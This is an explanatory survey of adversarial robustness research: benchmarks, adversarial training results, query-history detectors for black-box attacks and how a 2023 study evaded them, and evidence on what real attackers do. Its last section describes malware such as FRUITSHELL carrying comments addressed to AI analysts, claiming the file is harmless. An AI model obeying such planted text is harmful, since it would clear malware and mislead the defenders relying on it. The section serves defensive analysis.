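Detectors of rarely used connections never had a common test, so their scores depend on the attacks each team chose. Adversarial training had the same problem until 2020. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts how accuracy under PGD, the multi-step attack from Mądry and colleagues, became the usual measure of robustness, although the result depends heavily on how the tester sets up the attack. Researchers then settled on a standard set of attacks, and results since 2020 show fairly clearly what made image classifiers more robust and what the drawbacks were.

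### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. It combines four attacks and chooses their settings automatically, so nobody can flatter a defence by tuning the attack badly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists the four:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls. It raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR takes the same kind of steps but raises a ratio of differences between the network's class scores. Cross-entropy can fail when a network is extremely confident, because rounding turns the gradient into zero. Multiplying all the scores by 100 could therefore make a network look robust to APGD-CE, but it leaves the ratio unchanged.
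- FAB looks for the nearest point at which the predicted class changes.
- Square alters random square patches of the image and keeps the alterations that bring the network closer to an error.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. One of these attacks, Square, is simple but important. It needs no gradients, so a defence that only makes the gradient useless is unlikely to score well, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out.

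Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026).

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its largest table covers CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The PGD-trained network of 2018 scores 44.0% there, close to the 45.8% its designers reported. Four other defences in the table score between 0% and 1.4%.

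AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and a defence can end up suited to those four in particular. The maintainers of RobustBench therefore also invite adaptive attacks and record the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each model. For networks that rely on adversarial training alone, this figure is nearly always the same as the AutoAttack accuracy or lower by a few hundredths of a percentage point. The differences are larger for networks with unusual components. Accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.2% for one network built around a differential equation, and from 18.5% to 7.4% for another that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer.

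According to *Beyond Accuracy*, critics have also complained that AutoAttack alters images so much that a detector could easily spot the changes, and that its results depend on image resolution. The first complaint matters less than it may seem for adversarial training, which aims to classify altered images correctly whether or not the changes are detectable.

### What raised robust accuracy

A classifier can be wrong about an attacked image for two reasons. It may have been wrong about the original, or it may have been right but the original lay so close to a class boundary that a permitted change pushes it across. Hongyang Zhang and five co-authors separated these two kinds of error in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). RobustBench's figures imply that the PGD-trained network of 2018 makes the first kind of error on 12.9% of images and the second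 on 43.1%.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the input x, and L is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input with its correct label y. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The attacker looks for the change δ that shifts the probabilities most. The developer chooses β, which sets how much weight this shift gets relative to the ordinary loss.

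For example, suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 after the attack. Its ordinary loss is 0.105 and its divergence is 0.226. A second network gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, so its ordinary loss is 0.223 and its divergence is 0.026. With β at 5, the totals are 1.24 and 0.35, so training favours the second network. With β at 0.5, they are 0.22 and 0.24, so training narrowly favours the first.

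PGD training uses only the loss on attacked images, so developers cannot adjust how much weight clean accuracy gets, as they can with β in TRADES. The TRADES network on RobustBench misclassifies 15.1% of images without an attack and another 31.8% only when they are attacked, which gives a robust accuracy of 53.1%. Compared with the PGD-trained network, its clean accuracy is about two points lower and its robust accuracy nine points higher, although it was tested with a very slightly smaller perturbation budget. TRADES can also lead to gradient masking under certain combinations of β, batch size and learning rate, according to a 2025 finding cited by Talluri.

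Part of the improvement came from keeping a network's weights from an earlier point in training. In ordinary training, developers can usually continue for a long time without harming accuracy on new images. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting. To counter it, developers set some images aside, attack them at intervals during training, and keep the weights that perform best on them. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) describes this approach, and its network scores 53.4% on RobustBench with plain PGD training, about the same as TRADES, though its network is wider.

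Overfitting suggests a shortage of data, and training on more images did help substantially. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), the same type of network reached 57.1% robust accuracy with the standard training images and 65.9% with additional ones. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 85.3% to 91.1%.

Suitable photographs are scarce, so researchers turned to generated images. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step, and it can produce as many pictures of cats or lorries as a developer wants. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million generated images and reached 66.1% without the additional photographs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.7% with 50 million images from a better generator. The generator doesn't need any photographs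 beyond the original training set, and it seems to help by filling in plausible variations between those photographs.

Larger networks were also more robust. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested networks of four sizes, each with a million generated images. Robust accuracy was 56.7% for a small 18-layer network, 60.7% for one with 28 wide layers, and 64.2% for one with 70 still wider layers. Increasing the depth to 106 layers raised it only to 64.6%.

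The table gives some of the main results on CIFAR-10, using the lowest robust accuracy on record for each network.

| Year | Main change | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | Early stopping | None | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| 2020 | Larger network | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | Larger network and more data | Photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
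| 2021 | Generated data | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Better generator | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Better balance of size and data | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Without added images and large networks, progress has been modest. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses a small 18-layer network to compare methods for reducing the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. One method from 2023 reaches 81.9% clean and 49.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 52.1% and 24.3% on CIFAR-100.

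### Who holds the record

The benchmark study *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench now also lists an adaptive test in which MeanSparse's robust accuracy was 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the 2024 network in the last row of the table.

MeanSparse is a step that developers add to a network after adversarial training. It replaces activations close to their average with the average itself, on the theory that small fluctuations carry little useful information but plenty of the attacker's signal. The step is flat around the average, so its gradient there is zero. The adaptive test therefore used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, as the 2018 retest of thermometer encoding had done.

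The designers had applied MeanSparse to existing networks, so each network can be compared with and without it. MeanSparse appeared to add about 1.6 points to the best of these, the 73.71% network, but under the adaptive attack the altered network scored 0.6 points lower than the original. A second CIFAR-10 network scored 71.07% without MeanSparse, an apparent 72.08% with it, and 68.94% under the adaptive attack. For a CIFAR-100 network, the corresponding RobustBench figures are 42.66%, 44.78% and 42.25%. The altered networks may have scored lower than the originals only because they faced a stronger attack. Even so, there is no longer any evidence that MeanSparse makes a network more robust on these two datasets.

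*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a higher figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, for a network trained without adversarial examples. Its neurons behave like coupled oscillators and synchronise with their neighbours, which may stop a small disturbance from spreading. The network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another before it learns to classify. Both the oscillators and this pretraining seem necessary, since the oscillators alone gave 65.0% and a standard network with the same pretraining had almost no robustness.

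This result does not belong in the same ranking because the oscillators start in a random state, so the test needed a variant of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws. Habibi and colleagues offer the leaderboard figures only as context. They checked for gradient masking with black-box attacks and with adversarial examples built on another network. However, defences that rely on randomness have had a poor record since the 2018 retest. More recently, according to Talluri, defences that clean images with a diffusion model collapsed once testers computed their gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws. The oscillating network is also sensitive to its settings, since increasing each oscillator from two dimensions to four sharply reduced the network's robust accuracy.

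On ImageNet, the usual budget is half as large (4/255). In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% with a billion-parameter network trained on over a billion captioned images from the web. The largest adversarially trained networks before that had about 200 million parameters. The best ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison scores 62.1%.

Wang and colleagues made this feasible by reducing the computation needed for most of the training. For the long first stage they shrank the pictures to a quarter of their area and used a one-step attack. A short second stage used full-size pictures and a three-step attack. In tests on a smaller network trained on ImageNet alone, shrinking the pictures cut the first stage's computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.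 One-step training had failed in 2016 when researchers relied on it alone, but here it worked as preparation for training with the stronger three-step attack.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, but they rarely mention how well an ordinary network would have done. Without that baseline, a company considering a model with 84% clean accuracy cannot tell whether adversarial training lowered its accuracy by two points or ten. Bunzel supplied the comparison for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards.

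The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models depends on the baseline, so Bunzel used several. They include the best ordinary model on a public list of published results, the median model on that list, and the best model up to the year the robust model appeared. These models often have quite different designs from the robust ones, so Bunzel also looked up the accuracy of ordinary networks with the same architecture. He found an exact match for 90 models and used a closely related network for another 94. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points.

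| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The matched comparison better estimates how much accuracy adversarial training itself removes. The gap to the best ordinary model measures how much accuracy a buyer gives up, since a buyer can choose a different architecture. These averages include many old models. Among the ten most robust models on each leaderboard, the average gap to the best ordinary model is 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

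The record CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On a million unaltered images, that means about 63,000 errors instead of 5,000. Smaller ordinary networks of similar design reach 95% to 96%, which suggests that adversarial training alone lowers clean accuracy by roughly two points. The true loss could be larger, because the record network also learned from 300 million generated images that the ordinary networks did not have.

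#### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that some classification problems have a conflict between robustness and accuracy that better training cannot remove. Their argument uses an invented dataset with two classes. Each input has one strong feature, which indicates the correct class 95% of the time and which the attacker cannot change enough to matter. It also has many weak features. Each is only weakly related to the class, but together they identify it almost perfectly. The attacker can shift all the weak features just enough to make them look like those of the other class.

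A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To reach 99% accuracy on clean inputs, a classifier has to use the weak features too. The strong feature is misleading in 500 out of 10,000 inputs, so a classifier that makes only 100 errors must follow the weak features in at least 400 of those 500.

The attacker now flips the weak features of the 9,500 inputs whose strong feature is right. Each then looks exactly like one of the 500 misleading inputs, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak features the other. The classifier followed the weak features in at least 80% of such cases, but here the weak features are wrong. It therefore classifies at most 20% of the 9,500 correctly, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of no more than 19%. More training data would not help, because the classifier cannot distinguish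 the two kinds of input.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how closely real photographs resemble the invented dataset. Better data has raised both robust and clean accuracy. Between 2020 and 2023, the robust accuracy of one type of 70-layer network rose from 57.1% to 70.7%, and its clean accuracy from 85.3% to 93.3%, mainly thanks to generated images. Much of the conflict between them that researchers measured in 2020 therefore came from a shortage of data. The remaining gap is largest on CIFAR-100, where each class has few training photographs.

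Another approach is to combine the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, as a hybrid called MixedNUTS does. On CIFAR-10 it has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. The advantage is larger on CIFAR-100, where, according to RobustBench, the hybrid has 83.1% clean accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the most robust single network, and its robust accuracy is less than a point lower, at 41.8%. The operator has to run two networks for every image, but for many services that would be little extra computation for a gain of nearly eight points in clean accuracy.

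A developer can also change the images used in training. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* proposes leaving the most informative parts of each image unaltered so that the network can keep using them. The tests rightly let the attacker alter any part of the image.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

If data and size have helped so much, more of both might finish the job. In 2024, four researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried to work out how far this could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, by letting the generator take fewer or more steps. They then fitted a formula to the results,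 which for perfect images is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the TRADES loss on new images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images. Lower-quality images increase both the second term and E.

The formula implied that, with good images, the network and dataset should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with 100 times the computation should make each about ten times larger. The previous record holder was too large for its dataset. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third as large scored 71.6%, about a point higher. A larger run, with a 94-layer network and 300 million different generated images, produced the 73.71% record.

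Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. The record network had used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could easily be far off, but the conclusion that scale alone is impractical would hold even then.

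They attribute the ceiling to some attacked images no longer matching their labels. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under attack, and on average identified about 64% of them correctly. If people also recognised every image that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The researchers counted an image as valid if one person had identified it with high confidence or at least two of four raters had identified it. The fourth rater was GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. Most of these were too unclear to recognise. In the other 39%, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had turned a horse, say, into a passable picture of something else, which a budget of 8/255 was supposed to prevent.

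This happens partly because the network is robust. Patterns that people do not notice can change an ordinary network's answer, but an attack on a robust network has to change what the picture appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images built to attack ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look, while images built using robust networks fooled them more easily.

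The study was small, and its raters were members of the research team. They also misidentified more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, so the attack cannot account for all their errors. CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to make out even when unaltered. When the researchers removed the invalid images from the benchmark, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%. But they had looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so removing them could not have lowered its score.

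After this correction, people would still score about 96%, 17 points above the best network. This remaining gap is a real weakness in the network. The record has not improved since, and Bunzel found no model on RobustBench from later than 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues had called for better architectures and more efficient training algorithms instead of more scale, and Habibi and colleagues present their oscillating network as a response.

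### Attacks missing from the training

All these figures are for attackers who stay within the budget used in training, and real attackers have no reason to. For example, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could change a single pixel value by half the brightness range. That is about 16 times the largest change a pixel value undergoes in training against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255.

Some protection carries over to other kinds of change. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-parameter network only against ℓ∞ changes, but its accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks (ℓ1 is the sum of all the changes) was 14 and 13 points higher than that of any earlier network trained the same way. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. In most cases, adversarial training protected better against random changes than methods designed for that purpose, although the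 specialised methods kept more clean accuracy.

Image classifiers are less robust against an attacker who can choose from several types of attack and use whichever works. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robust accuracy on leading CIFAR-10 models when the tests include several ways of measuring the change to an image. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that Talluri summarises, applied nine types of attack at 20 strengths to 16 models. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. Any classifier will fail if the attack is strong enough, so this result depends as much on the strongest attacks in the set as on the models. Still, an improvement in the average can hide a type of attack against which the model has no protection.

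Physical attacks such as stickers and printed spectacle frames change a small area of an image by a large amount. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik found that the standard defences, PGD training and randomized smoothing, did very little against spectacle frames, stickers on stop signs or printed patches. They then trained networks on images in which an attacker could place a small rectangle anywhere and fill it with any pattern. Those networks were highly robust to the physical attacks in the study. Adversarial training can therefore work against such attacks, provided the developer guesses their general form in advance.

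Certified defences, such as formal verification, provide proofs that also cover attacks nobody has thought of, but they greatly reduce accuracy. A small network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020) has a clean accuracy of only 44.7% on CIFAR-10. Its proven robust accuracy at 8/255 is 32.24%, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The record network has more than twice that robust accuracy under attack, but no proof that a better attack won't lower it. A proof holds only for the stated budget and measure of size, so it doesn't cover an attack that uses a sticker. The software that produces the proofs can also be wrong, and Talluri cites a 2025 project that uncovered bugs in three established verification programs.

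The game of Go is a test of adversarial training outside image recognition, and in some ways a favourable one, because the best programs are far stronger than any person and already learn by playing against an opponent. Researchers had nevertheless found a way to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a group of stones with a ring of KataGo's own stones, then captures the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. As in other evasion attacks, the attacker controls only the input, here by choosing moves that lead to positions the program misjudges.

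In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developers had already added positions with such rings to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which the program trained against an attacker and a new attacker then trained against the program. For the third, they trained a program with a different type of network. Each defence gave some protection against the old attackers or seemed likely to, so the researchers trained new attackers, which won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against the program from the nine rounds and 78% against the new type of network. Most of the successful attacks were further variations on the ring, which the first two programs had met many times in training.

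## 2019 to 2026: monitoring deployed models and what real attackers do

Retraining KataGo helped only until someone trained a new attacking program. The researchers could do that in private because KataGo is open-source and they could train against a local copy. Many commercial models run only on their owners' servers, so an attacker who wants to practise against one has to send inputs to the live service. The operator can record those inputs and look for signs of an attack without examining the network's internals.

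### What an operator can watch

The simplest monitor checks each input on its own. A mail filter can block a message that contains a known malicious link, and an image service can hold back a picture that the model classifies with unusually low confidence. Such checks catch known attacks and clumsy ones, but they miss adversarial examples that look ordinary and that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors in 2017 and found no known property that distinguishes such images from ordinary ones.

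A second kind of monitor looks for drift, a change over time in the mix of inputs or of the model's answers. Suppose a filter handles 10 million messages a day and normally marks 40% of them, or 4 million, as spam. Chance alone typically moves that daily count by about 1,500. If a spammer gets 100,000 reworded messages past the filter, the count drops far below its usual range and somebody will probably investigate, but a drop of 100 would be indistinguishable from chance. Drift also has innocent causes, such as a public holiday or a new phone camera, so this kind of monitor is better at showing that a model has become outdated than at identifying an attacker.

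The third possibility is to look at an account's query history. Black-box attackers cannot compute the gradient, so many estimate it by trial and error. They alter an image slightly, send it, note how the answer changes, and repeat thousands of times. Each query may look harmless, but a long series of nearly identical images is unusual.

### Detecting the search for an adversarial example

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this observation. A neural network called a similarity encoder turns each queried image into a list of 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar lists to a picture and a rotated or brightened copy, and different lists to different pictures. The detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold,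 the service cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if they arrived as queries in random order.

In tests, two standard attacks that use only the predicted label always succeeded in the end. One needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, and the other needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377, so both set off about one alarm per 51 queries. The detector can hardly react faster, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears the history after each alarm. An attacker would therefore have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

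Chen and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks, which disguise each query so that it no longer resembles the others but still gets a useful answer. The most effective version used a second neural network to disguise the queries. It succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms. The researchers estimated that avoiding every alarm with a single account would cost about $1,500 per adversarial example at Google's prices at the time, if the service remembered the last 10,000 queries. Without the defence, the cost was $20.

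The main weakness is the reliance on accounts, since attackers can often create new ones cheaply. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compared each query with those of all users, and rejected suspicious queries instead of banning anyone. Comparing whole images would have been far too slow, because checking one ImageNet picture against a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight stores a short fingerprint of each image instead, which it computes as follows:

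1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 such runs.
3. It turns each run into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. A secret value goes into the calculation, so an attacker cannot predict the hashes.
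4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

If more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of any stored fingerprint, Blacklight rejects the query. Changing one rounded pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it changes less than one of the 50 hashes. Two pictures that differ in a few places therefore have nearly the same fingerprint, while unrelated photographs share almost no hashes. Fingerprints for a million images take up about 2 gigabytes, and the service can delete them once a day.

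Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four image datasets. Blacklight detected every attack before it was complete, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. For four of the attacks, it needed two to seven queries on average and flagged at least 95% of the attack's queries. The fifth attack, which starts from a quite different image, took 19 to 48 queries to detect. When Blacklight rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 tries. The 2019 detector raised one alarm per 51 queries, so it flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time.

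Blacklight also withstood its designers' adaptive attacks. An attacker who stopped after each rejection and waited for the daily deletion would have needed about three years to produce one adversarial example. But when a simulated attacker was assumed to know the exact gradient and needed only about three queries, Blacklight missed 19% of the attacks, because so few queries leave little to compare.

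### The 2023 retest

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, retested four query-history defences, including both of these. They reasoned that an attacker can learn something from every rejection about which queries the defence treats as too similar. They adapted six existing attacks to use this information and kept the defences running throughout.

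For each defence, the table compares the best older attack with the best new one. The older attacks considered include those with disguised queries. PIHA is a fingerprinting system like Blacklight, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. The last column gives the average number of queries in successful attempts. Where several new attacks had the same success rate, it shows the fastest.

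| Defence | Data | Best older attack | Best new attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 33% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 25% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight | Faces | 14% | 100% | 7,719 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 35% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 28% | 100% | 1,892 |
| PIHA | Faces | 39% | 100% | 175 |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 91% | 100% | 615 |

Nearly all of the older attacks' successes against Blacklight came from Square, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. When Square works, it often does so on the second query, before Blacklight has a history of queries to examine. Square only has to produce some wrong answer, which is easier than producing a particular one.

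The new attacks cost little more than attacks on an unprotected model. One of them needs about 900 queries on CIFAR-10 without a defence and about 1,500 with Blacklight. Across the tests, the additional queries would have cost between $1 and $18. Standard attacks were enough against the 2019 detector. They succeeded at least 98% of the time with no more than 21 accounts, and the fastest needed two. That attack uses the model's confidence scores, which the 2019 paper had ruled out, but an attack that uses only labels needed just three accounts.

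Chen and colleagues noticed in 2019 that cancelled accounts leak information. They calculated that an attacker would learn only about 5.6 bits per account and would need thousands of accounts to reconstruct the similarity encoder. That estimate may well be right, but an attacker only needs to learn roughly how different two queries must be to avoid detection.

Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rates that a broad class of these defences can achieve for a given false-positive rate.

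Even 0.2% may be optimistic for a real service, because the harmless traffic in these tests was separate photographs from a dataset. A customer who uploads frames from a video, or ten pictures of the same sofa, looks much more like an attacker.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a detector with stricter criteria, and reports that the 2023 attack succeeds against it only by adding so much noise that the image is no longer useful to the attacker. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need similar amounts of noise. Li and colleagues had also thought evasion would be extremely difficult, for a similar reason, so the argument needs to be tested by someone trying to break the new detector.

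### Attacks that leave no history

A detector that relies on query history cannot notice a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on another model and sends it to the service once. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their detector has this limit, and combined it with adversarial training on examples from other networks. Transfer attacks meant to cause any wrong answer succeeded 59% to 74% of the time against the ordinary network and 14% to 16% of the time against the adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained network also misclassified 14.6% of unaltered images, up from 7.8%, which would be a serious drawback for many services.

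The detector is equally useless if the model's weights leak or the developer publishes them. Some attackers don't need an adversarial example. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a classifier with 92% accuracy makes a mistake on about one picture in 13, so an attacker who will accept any error can keep sending different ordinary pictures until one is misclassified.

### How many alarms would be real?

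On a busy service, a detector that catches over 90% of attacks can still raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 106 is real. If an analyst needs two minutes per alarm, checking them all takes 42 people working eight hours a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

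A second detector that checks only the flagged requests can reduce the number of false alarms. If it catches 95% of the attacks among them and confirms 1% of the false alarms, analysts receive about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If one wrongly flags a blurry photograph, the other may well flag it too.

Counting alarms per account is also useful. An account that sends 1,000 requests a day would set off one false alarm a day on average. If false alarms occur independently, it would set off ten or more on about one day in nine million. Among 10,000 such accounts, that would happen about once every two and a half years, so ten alarms from one account in a day would be strong evidence of an attack. However, false alarms are not always independent, because the customer with ten pictures of the same sofa sets off several together,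 and an attacker can spread requests across ten accounts to keep the count for each one low.

### Two products that researchers evaded

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found that CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus program that uses machine learning, was strongly biased in favour of a particular video game. When they added text from the game to 384 malicious files, the program accepted nearly 90% of them. Cylance confirmed the weakness, disputed that it was universal, and promised customers a fix within days. The trick closely resembles one that spammers were using in 2004, when they added innocent words to their messages.

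The other case concerned Proofpoint's mail filter, which wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to learn what kinds of message would score well. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634. Pearce and Landers did most of the work on the copy, where Proofpoint could not have seen it. Operators can make such attacks harder by keeping the scores secret.

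In both cases the people responsible were researchers who published their results. Neither case tells us whether criminals do the same.

### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and left the decision to human experts.

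Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a few of the others more closely and found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades. They found no sign that anyone had used a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the failures to natural changes that the developers could not have predicted, which suggests that this company would have gained more from fresh training data than from adversarial training.

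They also studied a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an attack algorithm. A criminal would presumably prefer the quicker method, but research papers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries and ignore people's time.

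A larger study found phishers using a wider range of methods. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on 451,000 phishing sites collected between July 2021 and July 2023. Most did clearly worse than in their designers' own tests. One older system recognised 78% of the phishing sites, but it also flagged 93% of legitimate sites as phishing. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some phishers exploited weak points in the steps around the model, others closely imitated legitimate logos, and many made simple changes such as recolouring or removing a logo.

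Phishers can also avoid the model altogether. According to Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026), they increasingly use cloaking, which shows a harmless page to automated scanners and the malicious one to victims. The detector may classify the harmless page correctly. Adversarial training doesn't help against cloaking because the model never receives the malicious page.

The evidence is similar for network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding that nobody has documented a real intruder who used gradients. It adds that outsiders usually cannot query these detectors, and that the features of network traffic depend on each other too closely for an attacker to change them freely.

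Criminals might still find gradients useful. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, thinks the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks with no obvious common signature. Writing software has become much cheaper since he said that, so evidence from 2022 may not hold for long. Attackers can also use algorithms that don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best.

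### Malware that addresses the analyst's AI

Security companies now use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware authors have begun to put messages to these models in their files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, October 2026) reported that Cisco's security group Talos had found four malware families that do this, with 84 samples between January 2025 and July 2026.

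The first, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a comment, addressed to AI systems, that the file needs no analysis and only generates prime numbers. The comment has no effect when the script runs, but a language model that reads the file might treat it as reliable. In the following 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four authors.

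This evasion attack takes almost no effort and needs no queries, but it isn't very reliable. In Talos's tests, the best techniques influenced the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman also points out that defenders can always find the message, because it has to be in plain text for the model to read it. In practice, they still have to recognise messages with new wording. He recommends designing the analysis so that the model treats any text in a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

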